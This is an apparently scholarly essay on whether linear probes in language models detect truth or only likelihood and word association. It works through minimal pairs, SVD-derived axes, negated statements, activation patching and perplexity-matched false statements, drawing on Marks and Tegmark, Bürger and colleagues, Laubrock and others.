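When prompts differ in one word but end in the same token, the activation at that token still carries information about the changed word. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested this with arithmetic word problems. Each problem came in ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number, and the probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, which was the same in all ten. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified the digit with an accuracy of only 0.12–0.27, where chance is 0.10. When the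 average activation of the ten versions was subtracted first, accuracy averaged 0.79–0.88 in three models and reached 0.92–0.97 in a fourth. For a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, accuracy was 0.99–1.00 in the one model tested.

Subtracting a family's average, like subtracting one member of a minimal pair from the other, removes the context and makes a faint trace of the changed word readable. Vicidomini writes that the word's identity does not enter the pair difference when the sentences end with a full stop, but Shalev Merin's results make that doubtful. The experiments used digits and colours rather than facts, so they don't show how large the trace is in "The Sun is a star." They still give a reason to combine a shared full stop with crossed words, because the trace of "France" can remain in the activation without helping the probe if "France" appears in true statements as often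 as in false ones.

The full stop must also contain the information the probe is meant to detect. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests this on a question-answering task by setting activations to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, the model still answered well when almost everything except the full stops and question marks was zeroed, and performance collapsed when only those tokens were zeroed. In Gemma, punctuation alone was enough in only three layers, and it wasn't necessary in any of them. Results at the full stop may therefore depend on how a particular model stores information about a sentence.

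Even a perfect shared token would leave likelihood in place, as the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues shows. Its sequences consist of a subject $x$, an attribute $y$ and then a second subject chosen at random. A probe can read whether the first attribute was "true" from the activation at the second subject, although that token reveals nothing about the answer. Attention brings the following sum to that position:

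$$(\beta_1 u_{\hat{y}} - \beta_2 u_y) - (\alpha_1 e_x - \alpha_2 e_{\hat{x}})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the attribute that usually follows $x$, $\hat{x}$ is the subject that $y$ usually follows, $e$ and $u$ are the model's input and output vectors, and the coefficients are positive. If $y$ is the usual attribute, then $\hat{x} = x$ and $\hat{y} = y$, so the terms in each bracket partly cancel and leave a short vector. If $y$ is any other attribute, all four terms remain and the vector is longer. The next step rescales the activation to a standard length, which turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. In a trained version of the model, linear probes worked only after the rescaling.

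This mechanism would separate the two sentences of a minimal pair at their shared full stop, even in a model that represented frequency but not truth.

### An axis from pair differences

Vicidomini's probe direction comes from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers. Each row of the table $D$ is the activation difference for one pair, $d_i = h_i^{\text{true}} - h_i^{\text{false}}$. The decomposition $D = USV^{\top}$ gives a list of directions, and the first one, $v_1$, is the unit vector that maximises

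$$\sum_i (d_i^{\top} v)^2.$$

It is the single direction along which the members of the pairs differ most. Finding it doesn't require knowing which member is true. Reversing a pair changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$, but the direction depends only on

$$D^{\top}D = \sum_i d_i d_i^{\top},$$

and $(-d_i)(-d_i)^{\top} = d_i d_i^{\top}$. A mass-mean probe lacks this property, because reversed pairs would cancel in its average. Vicidomini needs labels for only two things after the pairs exist: to decide which end of the axis counts as true, and to score the result. Writing the pairs still requires someone who knows the facts.

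Because of the same property, the method picks out the largest difference within pairs, whatever that is. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the leading axis followed polarity rather than truth. It could follow likelihood in the same way. In the two-direction model of activations used earlier, the difference for a pair is $2\mathbf{u} + g_i\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the truth direction, $\mathbf{v}$ is the likelihood direction and $g_i$ is the pair's likelihood gap. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $g_i$ is 0 in half of the pairs and 4 in the other half, the average difference is $2\mathbf{u} + 2\mathbf{v}$, so a mass-mean probe weights truth and likelihood equally. The singular value decomposition gives likelihood 1.6 times the weight of truth, because squaring gives more weight to pairs with a large gap.

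Vicidomini tested whether pairs with unusually long difference vectors dominate the axis, which also bears on this question. Rescaling every difference vector to the same length barely changed the axis, with cosines of 0.966 to 0.984 between the original and rescaled versions in four models. In the example above, the same rescaling would give a cosine of 0.89. So a few pairs with huge likelihood gaps probably don't determine the axis. However, the test would not detect a gap of similar size in every pair, because rescaling would then change nothing.

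The evaluation uses five-fold cross-validation and keeps both sentences of a pair in the same fold, so the probe is never tested on a sentence after training on the other one in its pair. Vicidomini chooses the axis, its orientation and the best layer from the training folds only.

| Test set | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
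| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

These are AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 16. The curated set contains common facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. CounterFact covers more obscure facts, including the native languages of minor historical figures. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions.

Scanning 29 layers for the best result produces a good score by luck now and then, so Vicidomini added a permutation test. It randomly swaps the "true" and "false" labels within each pair, repeats the whole procedure including the search over layers, and records the best AUROC. For the curated pairs, the average over 200 repetitions was 0.588, and 95% of the scores were below 0.664. None reached 0.938. The estimated $p$-value is

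$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + 0}{200 + 1} \approx 0.005.$$

The test rules out chance and layer selection as explanations for the result. But swapping the labels also breaks their link with likelihood, so an axis that detected only the more probable member of each pair would pass just as easily.

The choice of curated facts makes it hard to rule out likelihood as the explanation. Vicidomini selected facts that the model reproduces when it completes a sentence, so the true word must be the more likely one in nearly all of these pairs. On CounterFact, the model produced the right answer to only 64 of 200 prompts (32%), and the AUROC was lower than on the curated facts.

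Across the Qwen2.5 models, the axis's AUROC on CounterFact rises from 0.705 for the model that completes 28% of the facts correctly to 0.844 for the one that completes 40%. Vicidomini concludes that truth is easier to read, and closer to one-dimensional, when the model has learned the fact. A probe that detected likelihood would also improve, because the completion test measures whether the model assigns a high probability to the true answer. Comparing the axis score with each pair's log-probability gap would help separate the two explanations, especially in pairs where the model assigns the false word a higher probability.

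The basic result holds in other small models. On CounterFact, the single axis scored between 0.616 and 0.876 in 14 models from six families, and the full probe scored between 0.644 and 0.903. All the models have fewer than four billion parameters, and Vicidomini is an independent researcher working alone, so other researchers need to replicate the exact figures and test larger models. Vicidomini has also withdrawn several earlier interpretations after they failed new controls, including a claim that falsehood appears as a rotation in a complex plane.

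### Copying activations between sentences

Minimal pairs can also show whether a model uses the information at a given position. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one sentence, replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the other sentence in the pair, and completes the run. Because the sentences differ in only one word, any change in the output must come from that word.

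Marks and Tegmark's experiment with Chicago and Toronto used such a pair. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi, before the statement about Chicago. After copying in each activation from the Toronto version, they recorded

$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE}).$$

The effect at the end of the statement means that the model uses information from that position when it judges the claim. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy, which shows only that the information is present. The position varies with the kind of statement. In LLaMA-2-70B, it was the full stop for the city statements but not for the Spanish translations.

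Shalev Merin gives an example of the difference between information being present in an activation and the model using it. Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences about the capital of the country where a given city is located, without writing the country's name. A probe could identify the country from the activation at the last token of the prompt with 0.92–1.00 accuracy. But replacing that whole activation with one from another prompt didn't change the answer.

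A successful patch still doesn't show which property caused the change. The activations for Toronto and Chicago differ in whether the statement is true, in how well the city fits "Canada", and in any remaining trace of the city's name. Shalev Merin found that such a trace can account for most of an effect. In one arithmetic task, the model had to work out an intermediate result from digits in the question. Replacing the part of the activation associated with that result changed what the model later wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after Shalev Merin excluded the directions that carry a copied digit.

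Marín copied activations from the run with the correct answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time, but this did not consistently restore the correct word in LLaMA-2-13B or Mistral-7B. Marín measured the score of the correct word after the wrong one had already appeared, whereas Marks and Tegmark measured a judgement about the statement. The information that the model uses to label a statement may have little effect on the word it writes next.

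## Negated statements and probes trained on probability alone

In nearly all minimal pairs, the true statement is also the more probable one. Adding "not" to both statements usually reverses this. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but "Paris is not in France" is more probable. A likelihood probe should therefore have an AUROC below 0.5 on negated statements, while a truth probe should stay above 0.5.

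### Negation in experiments on human readers

Psychologists used this design on people long before anyone probed a language model. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues showed volunteers sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" one part at a time. The volunteers indicated whether each sentence was true while electrodes recorded the voltage on their scalps. In affirmative sentences, the voltage was more negative after false endings than after true ones, from about 250 to 450 milliseconds after the ending appeared. In negated sentences, it was more negative after true endings.

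False affirmatives and true negations both pair terms that don't belong together, such as "sparrow" and "vehicle". Fischler and colleagues concluded that the brain response reflects this mismatch and not the falsehood of the whole sentence. They likened it to the N400, a negative voltage that peaks around 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its sentence. They also favoured a two-step account, in which readers first understand the inner claim ("A sparrow is a vehicle") and only then deny it. A response to mismatched words and a response to a false inner claim would look the same for these sentences, and the same ambiguity affects truth probes.

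One objection is that such sentences are strange. People mostly use negation to reject something that somebody might believe, such as that a whale is a fish, and nobody believes that a robin is a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, had students rate sentences for naturalness, then recorded the brain activity of 24 other students as they read the most and least natural ones. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" was natural, and "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" was not. In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, with or without negation. In the unnatural ones, this difference appeared only in affirmative sentences.

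Natural negations removed the conflict, but even the unnatural ones didn't reproduce the full reversal from 1983. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that the associations between words were weaker in their materials than in pairs like "robin" and "bird". The result for natural negation is still disputed. *Informative Use of Negation* describes a word-learning experiment in which "not" gave readers useful information but the N400 was insensitive to it.

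In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Ettinger tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on negated statements. BERT preferred "bird" both after "A robin is a" and after "A robin is not a".

### Why the correlation becomes negative

Larger models have the same tendency. Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". The way people use negation partly explains this. Someone might write "Paris is not in France" about Paris, Texas, but people rarely have a reason to deny that Paris is in Peru.

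Marks and Tegmark made their negated datasets by inserting "not" into the city statements and "does not" into the Spanish translations. The table's last column gives an estimate of how well log-probability alone would rank true statements above false ones. The estimate again assumes classes of equal size and normal distributions with equal spread.

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log-probability | Estimated AUROC of log-probability |
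|---|---|---|
| City locations | .85 | 0.99 |
| City locations, negated | −.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish translations | .95 | above 0.99 |
| Spanish translations, negated | −.89 | below 0.01 |

By these estimates, a probe trained on affirmative city statements will score close to 1 on other affirmative city statements whether it detects truth or likelihood. On negated ones, a truth probe should still score close to 1, while a pure likelihood probe should score around 0.13.

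The reversal is weaker for cities than for translations, and in both cases the negative correlation is weaker than the positive one. For cities, the averages of the true and false statements are 3.2 standard deviations apart without "not" and only 1.6 apart with it. Pooling the two sets therefore reduces the correlation between truth and likelihood but may not bring it to zero.

### Probes trained only on affirmative statements

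In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated versions of the statements, and the probes failed. This failure prompted Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, to look for a method that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

Vicidomini found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an axis built from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. When a true negation was compared with a false one, the probe scored the false one higher about 92% of the time. Its score therefore still separated the two well, but with the sign reversed. If "not" had merely disrupted the probe, the AUROC on negated statements would have been near 0.5.

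Probes don't always fail on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, question Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and propose that the outcome depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements containing the same facts, in models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe Bao et al.'s result as strong generalisation across simple logical transformations.

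In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that the outcome can change even within one model family. Laubrock compared two pretrained models with the versions their developers had fine-tuned on example dialogues. The prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, and the probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. The AUROCs below are converted from $d'$, the sensitivity measure Laubrock reports.

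| Model | Affirmative-trained probe on negations, before → after fine-tuning | Model's own answers on negations, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 → 0.98 | 0.27 → above 0.99 |

Before fine-tuning, both probes were close to the likelihood benchmark of 0.13, although that figure comes from a different model. Laubrock interprets this to mean that the direction encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the negation.

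The Apertus model's own answers had the same problem. Both pretrained models answered "False" almost every time, but the strength of their preference for "False" over "True" varied, so it could still be used to rank the statements. In Apertus, this ranking was mostly backwards. When the statement came before the question, the AUROC of the Apertus answers fell further, to 0.07. So an inverted probe doesn't always misrepresent the model, because the model's own answers can be inverted too.

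### The algebra of four statements

A fact can appear in four forms, depending on whether the statement is true and whether it contains "not".

| Form | Example | True? | Terms associated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $AT$ | Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| $AF$ | Paris is in Japan. | no | no |
| $NT$ | Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no |
| $NF$ | Paris is not in France. | no | yes |

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negations with two directions in activation space. One is a general truth direction, which separates true from false statements of either polarity. The other is a "polarity-sensitive" direction, which separates affirmative statements correctly and negated ones the wrong way round. To compute them, Vicidomini averages the activations for each form and takes a truth direction within each polarity:

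$$\mathbf{t}_A = \overline{AT} - \overline{AF}, \qquad \mathbf{t}_N = \overline{NT} - \overline{NF}$$

The general direction is proportional to the sum of these two and the polarity-sensitive direction to their difference. Rearranging the terms shows which statements each one compares:

$$\mathbf{t}_A + \mathbf{t}_N = (\overline{AT} + \overline{NT}) - (\overline{AF} + \overline{NF})$$

$$\mathbf{t}_A - \mathbf{t}_N = (\overline{AT} + \overline{NF}) - (\overline{AF} + \overline{NT})$$

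The sum is true statements minus false ones. The difference is the two statements about Paris and France minus the two about Paris and Japan. The polarity-sensitive direction is therefore arithmetically an association contrast, meaning statements that join associated terms minus statements that don't. This follows from the definitions, and Bürger and colleagues don't report it as a finding. The contrast groups the four forms in the same way as the brain responses of 1983.

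Despite its name, the polarity-sensitive direction doesn't separate affirmative from negated statements, and neither does the general direction. In both cases, each side of the contrast contains one affirmative and one negated statement, so any constant change that "not" makes to the activation cancels out.

The calculation would give the same result if the model represented the truth of the inner claim instead of association. "Paris is in France" is the inner claim of both $AT$ and $NF$, so the difference is also true inner claims minus false inner claims. A model that first evaluated the inner claim and applied "not" later, as in the two-step account of human reading, would have the same direction. Negated statements can't separate these two explanations, so a researcher would need inner claims that are true but join unassociated terms, or false but join associated ones.

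The algebra also gives the condition for an inverted probe. Write $\mathbf{G}$ for the sum and $\mathbf{P}$ for the difference. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the weights $\mathbf{t}_A$, and the average gap between its scores for true and false negations is

$$\mathbf{t}_A^T \mathbf{t}_N = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\lVert\mathbf{G}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{P}\rVert^2\right).$$

If the association contrast is longer than the truth contrast, true negations score lower on average than false ones. If the two contrasts are equally long, the averages are the same. If the truth contrast is longer, true negations score higher on average, so the probe transfers with the correct sign.

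Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between $\mathbf{t}_A$ and $\mathbf{t}_N$. If these two vectors are equally long, the association contrast is about 1.6 times as long as the truth contrast. This would explain why the singular value decomposition of Vicidomini's mix of affirmative and negated pairs didn't put truth first. The leading axis had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. If individual pairs differ little from the averages for their polarity, the decomposition depends on

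$$\mathbf{t}_A\mathbf{t}_A^T + \mathbf{t}_N\mathbf{t}_N^T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{G}\mathbf{G}^T + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^T\right).$$

When $\mathbf{t}_A$ and $\mathbf{t}_N$ have equal lengths, $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{P}$ are perpendicular, and the decomposition returns the longer of the two first. Vicidomini presents the axis as a polarity direction that emerged without polarity labels. By this calculation, the decomposition returned that axis because pairs differ more in association than in truth.

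### Changes across layers

The balance between the two contrasts changes as a model processes a statement. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for the city statements and their negations. In early layers, the direction from false to true for the city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular, and eventually they aligned. These angles imply that association is stronger at first, then the two contrasts are equally strong, and finally truth is stronger. This order fits their suggestion that "close association" comes before a more abstract concept.

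Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative city statements and tested it on negated ones. By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but they generalised well in the middle layers. The researchers also calculated how much of the truth-related variance each direction accounts for.

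| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | the larger share |

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions. Their results also call into question any conclusion drawn from a single layer, since probes trained on the same data are inverted at layer 7 but good in later layers.

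Association and the truth of the inner claim both explain the early probes better than sentence polarity does. The probes have been described as capturing surface features, especially polarity, but a feature that only registered whether a sentence contains "not" would have the same value for all affirmative statements. The early probes separate true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, so polarity is an unlikely explanation.

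The near-zero AUROC may also help to distinguish association from log-probability. A statement's total log-probability varies with the rarity of the city's name, which is why the estimate for the negated city statements is 0.13 and not 0. The almost complete inversion suggests a signal less affected by rarity, such as how strongly the two terms are associated. However, the log-probabilities come from LLaMA-2-70B, so this comparison needs to be repeated with scores from the probed model.

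The probe's success in later layers is some of the best evidence from negation that it had learned truth. The training statements did not favour truth over association, and a probe that had learned only association would have ranked true negations below false ones. The high AUROC therefore means that the probe gave truth more weight than association. But association may still contribute. If truth had a weight of 2 and association a weight of 1, a true negation would score 2 − 1 = 1 and a false one −2 + 1 = −1, so the ranking would be perfect even though a third of the total weight was on association.

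### Training on both polarities

Researchers can also put negations in the training data. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on city statements and their negations had higher average accuracy on the other datasets than probes trained on city statements alone. Most of the gain was on the negated Spanish translations, so training on "not" in one topic helped the probe with "not" in another. They saw a similar gain when they added "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements, even though these comparisons are very different from the test statements.

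The mass-mean probe trained on both city sets performed poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model, the one unexplained exception. Some of the successes are also less informative than they appear. In the two larger models, for example, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison labelled more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish translations correctly, but a likelihood probe could have done equally well because truth and log-probability almost coincide in that dataset.

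A high score on a mixture of both polarities is harder to explain away. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the terms are associated and $-1$ if they aren't, and let $n$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. In the four-form design, truth is the product $an$. Suppose that a linear probe can read only these two features, so that its score is $\alpha a + \beta n$:

| Form | Score |
|---|---|
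| $AT$ (true) | $\alpha + \beta$ |
| $AF$ (false) | $-\alpha + \beta$ |
| $NT$ (true) | $-\alpha - \beta$ |
| $NF$ (false) | $\alpha - \beta$ |

The four differences in probe score between a true and a false statement are $2\alpha$, $2\beta$, $-2\beta$ and $-2\alpha$. They cancel in pairs, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. To do better, a linear probe needs an activation in which the model has already combined the fact with the negation.

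This argument applies only when one probe has to handle both affirmative and negated statements. Laubrock reports that probes trained and tested on negated statements had perfect or near-perfect scores in every model. But in a purely negated dataset, the true statements are exactly those with unassociated terms, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting whether the terms are associated and reversing the sign. The scores therefore don't establish Laubrock's conclusion that the combination of fact and negation was available in the activations. The two pretrained models in which probes trained on affirmative statements inverted might not have represented the truth of the negations at all. Training one probe on both kinds of statement would test this.

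Vicidomini's general direction uses both affirmative and negated statements. Its AUROC on negated facts was 0.954, compared with 0.079 for the affirmative axis. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that estimates the truth and polarity-sensitive directions separately. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier labels simple statements with 94% accuracy and detects 95% of lies in role-play scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

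A reader of that summary asked whether the general direction is a real feature of the model or just a combination of other features. The question matters because, in this design, truth, association and polarity are each the product of the other two. If models tend to encode products of their features, a linear truth direction could appear even in a model that doesn't use it. According to the reply in the discussion of *Truth is Universal*, the experiments can't exclude a combination of features, but the direction still works on unseen topics, on new types of statement and when the statement ends in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop.

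Even a perfectly balanced set of four forms leaves some likelihood in the general direction. Association cancels exactly, because each pair of terms appears once with "not" and once without it. Likelihood cancels only if "not" reverses the gap between true and false statements without shrinking it. In the notation introduced earlier, with $\mathbf{u}$ for truth and $\mathbf{v}$ for likelihood, and with likelihood measured in standard deviations, the city statements give

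$$\mathbf{t}_A = 2\mathbf{u} + 3.2\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{t}_N = 2\mathbf{u} - 1.6\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{t}_A + \mathbf{t}_N = 4\mathbf{u} + 1.6\,\mathbf{v},$$

assuming that the spread within the classes is the same in both polarities. Training on affirmative statements alone would give likelihood 1.6 times the coefficient of truth. Training on both polarities brings this down to 0.4 times. To remove the rest, a researcher could give more weight to the negated statements or choose items whose likelihood gaps balance.

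### The word "not" and unnatural sentences

The signal that "not" itself adds matters little in the four-form design, because any constant effect cancels out. A problem remains only if "not" changes how strongly the model represents truth or association. $\mathbf{t}_A$ and $\mathbf{t}_N$ would then have different lengths, and neither their sum nor their difference would cleanly isolate one property.

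Number comparisons produce the same kind of reversal without any negation. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separate in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate in the same direction. A feature that tracks whether the first number is bigger than the second could produce the 13B reversal without involving likelihood, because it would agree with truth for "larger than" and disagree with it for "smaller than". An inverted AUROC shows that a probe has learned a feature whose relation to truth flips between the two sets, but identifying that feature takes further evidence.

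The unnaturalness of the sentences is a harder problem. A statement such as "The city of Paris is not in Peru" is true but pointless, and training text probably contains very few like it. A probe could fail on them because they are unusual. However, unfamiliar input alone should push the AUROC towards 0.5, and the reported values are often close to 0.

Replacing these sentences with natural ones could remove the separation between truth and likelihood that makes them useful. After "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very", the true word "dangerous" is presumably more probable than the false word "safe", so truth and likelihood would again be correlated in a dataset of such sentences. Nieuwland and Kuperberg similarly note, in discussing reader expectations, that people usually continue a negated sentence with something both true and informative. The negations that best separate truth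 from likelihood are therefore the ones people are least likely to write.

A compromise would be to use Nieuwland and Kuperberg's four-sentence sets, which people rated for both truth and naturalness. True negations averaged 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness in the natural sets and 1.93 in the unnatural sets, while their truth ratings were nearly the same (4.52 and 4.77). If a probe worked on the natural negations but inverted on the unnatural ones, likelihood or association would explain the inversion better than an inability to process "not". If it inverted on both, the probe would probably be ignoring the negation.

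### A probe trained on likelihood alone

Marks and Tegmark's second control trains a probe on likelihood instead of truth. Its dataset has 10,000 random texts of up to 100 tokens, generated by LLaMA-13B, the predecessor of the models they probed. Half of the texts end with the model's most likely next token, and the other half end with its 100th most likely. Because the texts make no particular factual claims, a probe can't use truth to separate the two classes.

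Marks and Tegmark then used probes trained on these texts to classify statements as true or false. The probes were accurate on datasets where truth and probability agree closely, such as the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark conclude that language models linearly represent information relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text.

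The experiment shows that a likelihood direction learned from random text is a poor truth probe, but not that a truth probe ignores likelihood. A probe that weighted truth and likelihood equally would beat the likelihood probe on many datasets and still make errors on probable falsehoods. Stronger evidence that truth probes don't merely track likelihood comes from those that succeed on negated statements, where likelihood is negatively correlated with truth.

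The random texts also capture only a narrow kind of likelihood, because the probe learns to distinguish an expected last token from an unexpected one in the middle of arbitrary text. In a factual statement, the unexpected word comes before the full stop, and the activation at the full stop has to retain that information. A likelihood probe trained on complete sentences that end with a full stop and vary in perplexity but not in truth might transfer much better. This probe's poor performance therefore gives only a lower limit on what a likelihood probe can achieve.

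### Why the likelihood direction changed the model's answers

The same probes produced a result that Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain. They tested whether each probe's direction affects what the model says about a statement. The prompt contained two labelled Spanish translations, one false and one true, and then a third translation for the model to label. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured the change in

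$$P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE}).$$

Each direction was scaled so that adding it to the average negative training example gives the same probe output as the average positive one. An effect of 0 means the model's answer didn't change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labels false ones.

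| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| City statements and negations | mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |

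The mass-mean direction from random text substantially affected the model's judgements, although it came from data with no truth labels and misclassified many statements. In the 70B model, it moved false statements towards "TRUE" more strongly than the direction from city statements did (.68 compared with .58). Marks and Tegmark suggest that the .95 correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish translations may explain this, but they leave the question open.

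That suggestion is plausible because they intervened only on affirmative statements, where making a statement look more expected and making it look more true should have the same effect on the answer. Laubrock's results add some support. The pretrained Apertus model's own true-or-false answers ranked negations backwards, as one would expect if the answers depended partly on how well the terms fit together. However, Laubrock didn't check whether the answers followed the association direction statement by statement, and neither of the two models is the one Marks and Tegmark used.

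Connecting truth and probability could help a model predict text. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, the network first memorises facts and only later learns to separate true from false sequences, which improves its predictions. Texts that end in the 100th most likely token contain the same mismatch between prediction and outcome that the toy model's truth direction detects. If large models use a similar signal, a direction built from such texts could influence their truth judgements without being a good truth classifier.

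A less interesting possible explanation is the scaling of the directions. A mass-mean direction includes everything that differs on average between likely and unlikely endings, and it may be long. If it had a cosine of 0.2 with the truth direction but was four times as long, adding it would move the activation 0.8 of the way from false to true. It would also change the activation substantially along other directions, which could disturb the answer. Scaling could also help explain why logistic regression, trained on the same texts, found a direction with much weaker effects in most conditions.

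A control with other directions of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to the size of the shift. In a related experiment, Laubrock shifted activations at the answer position along the direction that separates true from false negations. The controls were 50 random directions and 50 differences between random halves of the data, all of the same length as that direction. The shift moved answers the correct way by more than the controls did in the two fine-tuned models, but it had no reliable effect in the pretrained versions.

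Repeating Marks and Tegmark's intervention on negated statements would help separate truth from likelihood. In a model that judges negations correctly, adding a truth direction to "The Spanish word 'silla' does not mean 'chair'" should move the answer towards "TRUE". If the direction instead made the model treat "silla" and "chair" as a better match, and the model applied the negation afterwards, the answer should move towards "FALSE". The layer matters because an intervention after the model has applied "not" could have the same effect on affirmative and negated statements.

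## False statements matched to true ones in likelihood

Negated statements can separate truth from likelihood, but many of them are sentences that nobody would write. Servedio and colleagues used ordinary affirmative sentences instead. They rebuilt five of the six topics in the True-False dataset, choosing false statements that were about as easy for the model to predict as the true ones. They then trained and tested Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe on these statements.

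### Choosing the false value by perplexity

The procedure uses the same tables as the original dataset and takes one fact at a time:

1. Put the true value into a sentence template, then do the same with every other value that the data contain for that property. Call the whole list of sentences $C$.
2. Compute the perplexity of each sentence with the model that the probe will read.
3. Drop the fact unless its true sentence is among the 10% of $C$ with the lowest perplexity.
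4. Keep only the false sentences whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true one. Call these $C^*$.
5. Draw one sentence from $C^*$, with weights that favour low perplexity:

$$\mathrm{NormPP}(c) = \frac{\mathrm{PP}(c) - \min_C \mathrm{PP}}{\max_C \mathrm{PP} - \min_C \mathrm{PP}}, \qquad P(c) = \frac{e^{-\mathrm{NormPP}(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C^*} e^{-\mathrm{NormPP}(c')}}$$

Before sampling, they keep only the ten sentences with the highest weights, then narrow these to the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability. The perplexities come from the probed model, so LLaMA-2-7B and OPT-6.7B get different datasets.

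Suppose the fact is "Osh is a city in Kyrgyzstan" and the data contain 60 countries. The true sentence has a perplexity of 10.0 and ranks third, so it passes step 3, where the cutoff is sixth place. The limit in step 4 is 11.0. The table shows five of the false candidates, with invented perplexities. The other 54 have perplexities between 11.5 and 48.0.

| Country | Perplexity | Below 11.0? | Normalised perplexity | Weight | Chance of selection |
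|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 8.0 | yes | 0.00 | 1.00 | 35% |
| Kazakhstan | 9.5 | yes | 0.04 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Turkey | 10.8 | yes | 0.07 | 0.93 | 32% |
| China | 11.5 | no | – | – | 0% |
| Suriname | 48.0 | no | – | – | 0% |

The limit of 1.1 almost entirely determines the result, and the weights have little effect. The least plausible country stretches the scale so much that all the candidates that survive step 4 fall near zero.

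That limit stops a false sentence from being much less probable than the true one, but not from being much more probable. In the example, the false sentence has the lower perplexity in 68% of draws, and Servedio and colleagues report that this often happened in their data too. Truth and likelihood are therefore slightly negatively correlated in their set, and a probe that tracks only likelihood should score somewhat below chance on it. This makes a good score more convincing than it would be on an evenly matched set.

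Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a sentence, which reduces the effect of the word that makes it true or false. This matters less here because the template sentences are short. If both sentences have eight tokens, then under the limit the true one can be at most $1.1^8 \approx 2.1$ times as probable as the false one.

### Which facts survive

Servedio and colleagues include step 3 to test only facts that the model knows. If a model has never learned a fact, its activations can't show whether a statement of it is true. Keeping only known facts makes the set easier for a truth probe, which counteracts the difficulty added by the plausible falsehoods. The filter is also a rough test of knowledge. Servedio and colleagues cite findings that models often assign similar perplexities to sentences from their training data and sentences outside it.

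Step 4 removes facts whose true value is much more likely than any false one. If the true sentence had a perplexity of 5 and the closest false sentence had 8, no false candidate would qualify and the fact would be dropped. This probably happens with facts like "Paris is in France". The remaining facts have a true value near the top of the list and false values close to it in likelihood.

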